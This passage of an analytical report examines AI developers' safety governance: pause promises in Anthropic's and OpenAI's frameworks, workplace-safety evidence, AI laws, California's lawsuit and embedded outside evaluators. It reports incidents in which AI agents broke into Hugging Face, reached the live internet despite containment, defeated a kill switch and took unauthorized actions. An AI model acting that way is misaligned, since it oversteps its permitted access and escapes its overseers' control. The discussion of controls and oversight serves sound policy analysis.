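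Robinson objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge. He wants safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. Learning from releases is sensible when the harm is small and reversible, but it is a bad way to find out whether a model can help someone cause an epidemic.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The second claim is supported by its announcement in August that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. But it took these steps after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which is close to the pattern Robinson describes. The reply also leaves open whether the reviews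 are thorough enough. Robinson is one former employee, though few people were better placed to judge.

OpenAI had shown earlier signs of hurry. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, its head of preparedness, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". That could be true of the tests, which computers can run faster, but people still need time to read and debate the results. OpenAI could publish how long testing and human review each take, so that readers could see which had shrunk.

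### The case for procedures

Procedures can work very well, at least in a workplace where managers pay attention to them. In *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (2002), the psychologist Dov Zohar changed what supervisors did without changing the machines. Researchers repeatedly asked workers about recent conversations with their supervisors, and each week they told the supervisors how often those conversations had concerned safety. The supervisors' own managers saw the same information.

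The odds ratio for minor injuries was 0.25. If 20 workers in 100 would otherwise have been hurt, this means about 6 would be.

The trial's results may not apply to AI companies. The trial counted minor injuries, which are common enough to give supervisors regular feedback, while AI companies are trying to prevent disasters that may never have happened before. The workers also wanted to avoid being hurt, whereas a researcher who skips a safety check usually puts other people at risk. Still, AI companies could copy the method, for example by giving a research director weekly figures on how many alerts each team cleared within OpenAI's 30-minute limit.

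The nuclear industry's handbook gives another idea of how much practice matters. Take a release review with 40 steps. If staff tick off each step as they go, the handbook's chance of omitting any one step is 0.003, so the chance of missing at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.003)⁴⁰ ≈ 11%.

If the procedure exists but staff do not use it, the chance per step is 0.05, and the chance of missing at least one rises to about 87%. The written procedure is the same in both cases. (The calculation treats the steps as independent, and hurried staff may well skip several together.)

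Engineering controls cannot replace some staff decisions. A classifier can block a request about a pathogen, but people have to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

### What hospitals learned from the hierarchy

Hospitals tried to use the hierarchy of controls before anyone applied it to AI. In *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (2018), Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods used NIOSH's levels to sort 42 measures that clinical teams in four English hospitals had planned for controlling hazards they found in their own work. They classed 35 as administrative controls, six as engineering controls and one as substitution.

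The teams may have chosen weak measures, or the hierarchy may suit hospitals poorly because so much of medicine consists of skilled people making decisions together. Liberati and colleagues allow for both interpretations, and warn that hospitals could miss good opportunities to improve safety if they choose measures by an unsuitable ranking. Their study cannot show which interpretation is right, because it classified plans and did not measure whether patients came to less harm.

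Investigations after serious accidents also tend to favor weaker measures. In *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (2018), Hibbert and colleagues graded 1,137 recommendations from 227 investigations in Australian hospitals. They rated 8% as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak, and found no strong recommendations in 72% of the investigations. The most common recommendations were to revise a policy or document, or to train staff. This may be because investigators can usually order a training course, while redesigning equipment takes money and someone else's consent.

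The same procedure can vary greatly in its effects, as surgical checklists show. Haynes and colleagues (2009) studied eight hospitals around the world that introduced a safety checklist, and found that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, where the rate barely changed after hospitals adopted checklists, from 0.71% to 0.65%, even though they reported using them in nearly every operation. There are several possible explanations for the difference. Ontario's hospitals had less room for improvement, the first study had no comparison group, and staff in Ontario may often have ticked the boxes without holding the conversation that the checklist was meant to prompt.

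AI companies have less excuse than hospitals for relying on staff to remember procedures. Most of their work already passes through software, which can enforce a two-person rule for releases as well as for access to model weights.

### Monitoring, authority and records

A procedure starts to work when someone measures whether people follow it, as Zohar's researchers did every week. Anthropic plans similar checks on a larger scale for models that could dramatically speed up research. It would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from its published principles. Such a search might catch an accident like Google's within hours, if someone acts on the result.

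The people who see the warning also need the authority to stop work. If stopping a training run overnight costs $50,000, and an alert has a 1% chance of being the start of a $20 million breach, letting the run continue has an expected cost of $200,000, four times the cost of stopping it. An engineer who has to justify every stop to an impatient manager will still tend to let the run continue. A company can counter this by allowing any on-call engineer to stop a run and requiring somebody from another department to approve the restart. At OpenAI, such a rule might have delayed the return to testing after the July outage.

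Internal controls are hardest to enforce against the people at the top of a company. For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt controls strong enough to restrict even a company's chief executive and its most privileged technical staff. This is a recommendation rather than a commitment by Anthropic.

Records let outsiders check whether companies follow these procedures. Some companies now have outside evaluators working inside them, but most readers see only the published reports, which describe the reviews a model passed. A company could also publish the date of each review, how many launches it delayed or refused, and how often executives overruled the reviewers. If 30 models in a row had passed without conditions, readers could not tell whether all 30 were safe or the reviewers would have approved any model. A dated record of one refusal, with the reason,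 would be much better evidence that the procedure works.

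## Promises to pause training or withhold a model

A release review can delay one product. Some companies have promised to go further and stop developing a model, or keep it from customers, if they cannot make it safe. Most of the frameworks METR surveyed set conditions for doing so.

These promises belong at both ends of the hierarchy. A pause that starts early enough is elimination, because a model that nobody trains cannot help anyone build a weapon. But the promise itself is an administrative control that depends on a few executives. It applies when they have the most to lose by keeping it, because an unusually dangerous model is probably also unusually valuable. Investors can add to the pressure. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about AI's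 dangers, though another investor found the company's warnings credible.

A pause is also a weaker backup than it looks, because the executives who would order it when other safeguards are inadequate are often the ones who approved those safeguards. A process engineer would therefore not count the pause and the safeguards as independent layers of protection.

### How much of the hazard a pause removes

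If a company never starts a training run, the dangerous model does not exist. If it stops training only after tests reveal a dangerous ability, the weights are already on its servers, where somebody could steal them. If it finishes the model but withholds it from the public, its own staff may still be using it. Withholding is probably the easiest of these promises to keep, because the company loses sales but can continue its research.

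*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post about the first version of that policy, objects to stopping only when a model reaches the most dangerous level, since by then the company has already built the dangerous model. The post suggests stopping when further development could plausibly bring a model to that level. Stopping earlier fits the hierarchy better, but the company would have to forecast what training will produce, and it would sometimes stop a training run that would have been harmless.

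### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, and its promise to pause changed several times.

| Version | What it promised about pausing |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause if safeguards are not ready before models reach the next level; exception for an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Do not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards; wider exception |
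| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases |

According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version of the exception covered something like a reckless "bad actor" about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to act.

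The promise had some effect before anyone had to carry it out. Anthropic credits the policy, an administrative control, with pushing it to develop classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, an engineering control it needed to comply with its own standard.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

As with weight security, Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone would leave less careful companies to set the pace. It also said that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act and that one company might be unable to build some safeguards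 alone. It could have defined the higher standards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Williams and Freund report the further justification that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. A declaration would have forced the company to pay for expensive safeguards or stop work.

Invented numbers show what the collective-action argument has to assume. Suppose three developers each create an independent 2% chance of a catastrophe. The total risk is

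1 − (1 − 0.02)³ ≈ 5.9%.

If one of them stops, the total falls to about 4%. The pause would leave the world no safer only if the risk from each of the other two rose by half, to about 3%. That could happen if they sped up or lost the benefit of the careful company's safety research. Anthropic writes that a lone pause "could result in a world that is less safe", but its policy gives no estimate of how likely this is. The argument is also much stronger against leaving the race for good than against stopping for two months, after which a company would still have its researchers and most of its influence.

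### Delays that depend on competitors

Anthropic replaced the general promise with a roadmap of non-binding goals, regular risk reports and three promises about competitors. In the risk reports, Anthropic must state the absolute level of remaining risk, state whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. Anthropic could therefore report that the risk is high and still release the model. Williams and Freund expect such a report to attract much less attention than a pause, which would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously.

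The promises about competitors use the term "highly capable" for a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
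| All competitors at that level can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these requires a delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which may be the most likely situation. If Anthropic had four such competitors, each with an 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, the chance that all four could make one would be only 41%. The second promise therefore applies less often as the number of competitors grows.

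Anthropic must also have clear or strong evidence about other companies before either duty to delay applies, and it concedes that it will often lack the information. Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if others fell short. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. The default when evidence is lacking is therefore to continue. Engineers usually design dangerous equipment to default to safety instead, for example with valves that close when they lose their signal.

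### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Many people had understood the old promise as binding. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting that impression, and note that some critics think the commitment was stronger than the company now suggests. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his personal views, Holden Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He accepts that readers could easily have seen the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast".

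Karnofsky has the better case on the wording. Anthropic changed the rule through its own procedure, before its models reached the levels at which the rule would have become hardest to keep. But this defence also supports the critics' most important point, which is that if a company can withdraw a promise once it expects the promise to become hard to keep, outsiders should not treat that promise as much of a constraint.

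Williams and Freund compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and relied on the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last. Anthropic could also have promised a pause of limited length, such as two months, with a public explanation of what was missing. The pause would still have served as an alarm, and Anthropic would have fallen much less far behind.

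### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The company revised the definition twice after February. In April, it clarified that the doubling referred to the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity. In July, it added that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

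On 10 November, the company announced in an amendment to its share-offering prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. The document describing its Claude Mythos 5.2 model, dated a day earlier, said that the model had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

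Anthropic had written its original promise for this kind of moment, but had withdrawn it less than nine months earlier. Williams and Freund trace the doubling test to a threshold in the old policy. Under that policy, Anthropic would have had to have adequate safeguards, pause, or publicly invoke the exception.

Under Anthropic's July version, meeting the threshold does not by itself require a pause. The first promise about competitors covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but it also requires clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model. Anthropic is unlikely to have that evidence about a rival like OpenAI. Anthropic also says in the July text that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises do not cover, which leaves the decision entirely to its leaders.

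### OpenAI's promise to halt

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels of dangerous capability. At the High level, the company promises not to release a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the Critical level, it also promises safeguards during development, and to "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of these tests:

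- Without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets.

On its own, the halt clause would let OpenAI resume as soon as it had written a standard. The separate requirement for adequate safeguards during development mostly prevents this, though OpenAI's leadership decides what is adequate.

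OpenAI's promise also depends on competitors. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. This is closer to Anthropic's old policy than to its new one, because OpenAI stays strict when it is uncertain.

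The two companies also set different thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace, while OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman AI researcher or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. A company could pass Anthropic's threshold well before it had to halt under OpenAI's.

### The dispute of July 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, several AI safety advocates argued that the company had already reached the Critical level. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" one that met the definition. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed on a plain reading but saw room for argument, because the attack might not have shown flaws "of all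 severity levels", which could require something as serious as deep control of an operating system.

That objection applies only to the first test. The second requires a new attack strategy against well-defended targets, and the agents had planned and carried out their attack without human guidance. The dispute had no clear answer because whether their strategy was new enough is a matter of judgement. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical, but said it would publish a technical report after a review.

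OpenAI had been in a similar argument in February, when critics accused it of skipping safeguards that its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. It replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. In both cases, OpenAI interpreted the rule itself and stood to lose from a strict reading.

### What OpenAI paused

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack. It had reached that conclusion the night before. By October it had stopped or restricted work several times.

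| When | What OpenAI stopped | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| July, after the breach | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | Approval job by job under new controls |
| 7 August | Internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements | Meeting those requirements |
| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks of security work |
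| Announced 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Evidence from smaller runs that safeguards work and models behave as intended |
| 20 September to 1 October | The run in which an agent reached the internet, then other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Confirming the repair and further attack tests |

These steps were real and, by OpenAI's account, expensive, but they were not the complete halt described in the framework, because some training of Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI could reply that the clause did not yet apply, because "cannot rule out" is not the same as reaching the Critical level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) blurred this distinction by reporting that the company had determined that Astra was a Critical risk.

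The decision of 7 August is the best evidence that a written threshold can influence a company. Test results led OpenAI to restrict a model before anyone had reported harm from it. But the decision came less than a month after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the breach specifically, though in its announcement it gave both the breach and the Astra results as reasons for urgency. Nobody can tell whether the test results alone would have been enough.

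The September pause began after an agent reached the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not do this. The argument for continuing had therefore failed, and OpenAI stopped until it had repaired and retested the system. The written assumption made it easier to see when to stop than a broad definition of dangerous capability had in July.

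OpenAI may still change its promise. In 2025, it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026, it had not yet done so, though Astra may already have reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was planning the update.

### The two records compared

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work after something went wrong, although OpenAI kept its rule and Anthropic withdrew its own before it faced a serious test. OpenAI paused after an accident. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes Anthropic's pauses after three incidents it disclosed in July. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and halted its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It also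 moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job.

Anthropic disclosed these pauses on 1 September. Less than two weeks earlier, it had maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

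OpenAI's record is somewhat better evidence of willingness to stop than Anthropic's, because its September pause covered nearly all work with its most capable models, while Anthropic's pauses covered selected tests and training environments. But OpenAI also had more reason to stop, because its accident was more serious. The pauses with known dates were also short. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, a delay that a leading company can probably tolerate. None of these cases shows what either company would do if adequate safeguards needed six months of work and a competitor was about to release a similar model.

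### What would make a pause automatic

Other industries have rules that stop operations without a manager's decision. For most of the trading day, American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7%. They close for the day if it falls 20%. Nuclear reactors shut down automatically when instruments detect power or pressure outside set limits. American reactor licences also typically give the operator 72 hours to repair a failed emergency generator. If the repair takes longer, staff must shut the reactor down, even if the company loses electricity sales.

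These rules all rely on something easy to observe, such as a price, a pressure or a broken generator. No instrument can measure whether a model could "dramatically accelerate" research, so a company cannot simply connect its current thresholds to an off switch. But it could set up an automatic stop for when evidence of safety is missing.

Anthropic's earlier policy suggests one way to do this. From October 2024, it called for a full assessment after either six months of other improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. A company could build a similar limit into the software that assigns chips to training jobs. The software would stop a run at the limit until reviewers had recorded a completed assessment. If training methods had become twice as efficient, a run would reach the fourfold limit with only twice the raw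 computing power. Estimating efficiency takes judgement, so an automatic lock would work better with a lower limit on raw computing power, which software can count.

Such a lock would turn part of the promise into an engineering control. It would not test the quality of the assessment, and it might fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed in the September incident. People can also undo an automatic safeguard. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

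If the chief executive can release the lock alone, the pause still depends on one person under commercial pressure. Anthropic could require a second key held by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and another company could require one held by an outside evaluator. (A later section covers proposals for governments to hold that power.) Executives could still order engineers to remove the lock, but the engineers could refuse or report the order.

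## Laws, inspections and outside auditors

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because nobody outside the company had the power to enforce it. A law can provide that power, and an outside auditor can at least reveal that a company has broken a promise. Workplace regulators have used laws and inspections for decades, and researchers have counted how many injuries occurred afterward.

### What workplace laws achieved

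*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies. Eight of these tracked injuries or deaths over 6 to 21 years to examine American laws. The results varied, as four of the laws show. (The 95% confidence interval is the range of odds ratios reasonably compatible with the data.)

| Law | What it required | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
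|---|---|---|---|
| Needlestick injuries in health care | Safer devices | 0.68 | 0.66–0.70 |
| Surface mining | Training | 0.59 (permanently disabling injuries only) | 0.53–0.66 |
| Teenagers driving tractors on roads | Education | 0.58 | 0.21–1.60 |
| Machinery lockout | Cutting and locking off the power before repairs | 1.05 (deaths) | 0.87–1.27 |

The needlestick law has the clearest result. The mining figure looks better, but injuries of other severities did not follow the same pattern, so Dyreborg and colleagues do not attribute that figure to the training. The tractor study had too little data to distinguish a large benefit from harm.

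The needlestick law dealt with one narrow hazard and required an engineering control. Once a hospital had replaced its old needles, the new ones could protect even nurses who didn't know about the law. The mining law required only training, which is an administrative control. The lockout rule requires a physical lock, but it is an active control because someone has to fit the lock before every repair. Low compliance may explain why the study found no benefit, but deaths are rare enough that the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

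None of these studies assigned the law at random, so other changes in hospitals may account for part of the fall in needlestick injuries.

### Inspections and voluntary advice

Inspections had smaller effects than the needlestick law. The pooled odds ratio was 0.93 at medium follow-up, and somewhat lower in the few studies with shorter or longer follow-up. If 100 workers in 1,000 would otherwise be hurt, an odds ratio of 0.93 reduces that to about 94, and 0.68 reduces it to about 70. The only straightforward randomised trial of inspections, in Ontario, found practically no effect (0.99).

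The same trial offered other firms voluntary consultations, in which a safety adviser reviewed their practices and helped them plan improvements. The odds ratio for consultations was 1.05 (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.20), so the trial gives no sign that the advice helped. A study in Washington state found that inspections slightly reduced injuries, but could not show that consultations did.

Inspections can only be as useful as the rules that inspectors enforce. Suppose a rule prevents a share *e* of accidents wherever people follow it, and a share *c* of workplaces follow it. The rule then prevents

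*c* × *e*

of all accidents. If a device prevents 40% of accidents, raising compliance from 50% to 90% increases the benefit from 20% to 36%. If a training course prevents none, perfect compliance still prevents none. Dyreborg and colleagues make the same point about the mining and tractor laws, which legislators passed with little evidence that the required training worked.

Small effects can still be valuable across a whole economy. The European Union has about 3.2 million non-fatal workplace accidents a year, and preventing 7% of them would spare more than 200,000 people. AI regulators cannot rely on a small effect adding up in this way, because they supervise perhaps a dozen developers and are trying to prevent a few very large accidents.

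### What AI laws require

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act contains its own short hierarchy of controls. For each risk, a developer must:

1. eliminate or reduce it through design and development, as far as technically feasible;
2. where appropriate, add control measures for risks that it cannot eliminate;
3. give the organisations using the system the necessary information and, where appropriate, training.

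This is close to Guide 51's order of design, guards and information. But Article 9 covers only "high-risk" systems, a legal category for uses such as screening job applicants or assessing borrowers. A company that builds a credit-scoring system on a general-purpose model must follow the order for that system, but the model's developer does not have to follow it for the model itself, even though it is the model that might help someone build a weapon.

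The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. The code requires each company to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria.

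Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed similar laws for large frontier developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the first two laws, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the third.

| Law | Start | Documents and reports | Outside checks | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Framework, report on each model, serious incidents | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Adequate safety and security measures, mostly of the company's choosing |
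| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published framework, incident reports within 15 days | No compulsory audit | Those in the company's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No compulsory audit | Those in the company's own framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to the other two states | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Those in the company's own framework |

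Most of these duties are administrative controls. Bengio and colleagues likewise describe governments' frameworks as focusing largely on transparency and risk assessment. The EU comes closest to requiring barriers. In its code, it asks companies to name the attackers their security should withstand, a detail missing from OpenAI's published security promises. But unlike the needlestick law, none of the laws in the table requires every company to install a particular kind of protection.

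California's law also protects whistleblowers. This could make a company's internal complaint procedure more useful, because an employee who gets no answer there can go to the state with less fear of losing their job.

The EU can impose much larger fines than California or New York. Each state can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about 26 minutes of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company, 3% would be $600 million.

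### When the law enforces a company's own promises

SB 53 makes a company's framework enforceable. This fixes one weakness of voluntary promises but gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that writes "we will run classifiers on all traffic" can violate its framework more easily than one that writes "we may consider classifiers where appropriate".

Many frameworks already use the second kind of wording. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so better promises are possible. The scores measure what the companies put in writing, which may be more or less than they do. Stelling and colleagues also note that what counts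 as a violation under SB 53 remains legally unclear, and vague wording makes that problem worse.

A company can also keep its legal commitments separate from its more ambitious ones. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets SB 53 and the EU code. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. The Preparedness Framework also contains the promise to halt development at the Critical level. If a court treated only the Frontier Governance Framework as enforceable under SB 53, OpenAI could break that promise without violating SB 53.

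Compulsory audits would help most where a framework is specific. An auditor can determine whether a company tested a model before a stated date or encrypted its weights, but can hardly fault it for not doing something it only said it might consider. Illinois's audits could therefore make good frameworks more reliable but change little at companies with weak ones.

### California's suit against OpenAI

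On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It cites two older laws not written for AI. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, an interference with rights a community shares.

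The first claim relies partly on OpenAI's public assurances that it tested models in secure sandboxes under close monitoring, which the state alleges were misleading. If the state wins on this point, companies will have a stronger reason to check that their safety statements are true, but they may also make fewer of them. The nuisance claim doesn't have that drawback, since a company can endanger the public whether or not it has promised to be careful.

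*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also points to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. These are reasonable points about its conduct after the attack, but the state's main complaint is about its conduct beforehand.

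According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two counts may use different definitions, and some of the incidents may have been trivial, but a subpoena still revealed information that readers of OpenAI's reports could not have known. California also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, so even legal powers do not guarantee full access.

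The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

California's request for a court order to change OpenAI's practices is the most important one for the reliability of safeguards, because OpenAI could not revise an injunction whenever it likes, as it can its own framework. A judge could, for example, require OpenAI to keep certain tests on an isolated network. But this approach acts late. California sued four months after the attack, and a court order at that stage resembles a workplace investigation that recommends a new guard after somebody has been hurt.

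### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator based at an AI company might notice a problem earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and outsiders cannot observe these by questioning the model.

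In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same access. Both companies have since started doing so, on different terms.

| Evaluator | Company | People and period | What they can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
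| METR | Anthropic | Six people, continuing | Employee-like access for risk assessments |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert controls during training, testing or internal use |
| Transluce | OpenAI | A team on site, six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |

Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

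OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also names METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This right is valuable because readers can then tell whether an evaluator found no problem or had no chance to look. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise sets out the conditions its staff will work under.

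These arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly meets the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but he does not think it meets Altman's pledge. OpenAI could still expand the pilot, so the pilot's terms in 2027 will show more about whether the company intends to keep that promise.

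Even when a company cannot block a report, its redactions can remove much of the report's value. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe which important evidence was missing, so readers know where they have to rely on METR's judgement.

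Evaluators may also soften their own reports. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices are reasonable, but an evaluator that needs a company's cooperation has a reason to keep making them.

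*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. The main objection is that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced METR's new access, but Anthropic can still revoke METR's authority, whereas a bank cannot expel its regulator for writing a critical report.

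Bridges and Clark's conditions for outside checkers in chemical plants include independence and an incentive to report mistakes. METR seems to meet these two conditions in part. It has a reputation to protect, and in November it showed evidence of independence by saying that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, so its incentives are mixed.

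An embedded evaluator is like a factory inspector who never leaves, which removes one of OSHA's old difficulties with respirators. The evaluator still has no power to stop a training run, and companies take part voluntarily, as the firms in the Ontario trial did. The main difference from those consultations is that the findings are published, so a company that might ignore private advice could lose customers or face action from a regulator after a critical report. No study has yet measured how much this pressure changes what AI companies do.

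### The case for binding standards

The best argument for laws that require specific safeguards is that they bind competitors too. A careful company would lose much less by meeting a standard that every developer had to meet, which would address Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause. The needlestick law also suggests that such a standard can work when the hazard is well defined and the remedy is a device.

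In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legislation for frontier developers but opposes a general pause. The legislation would require developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

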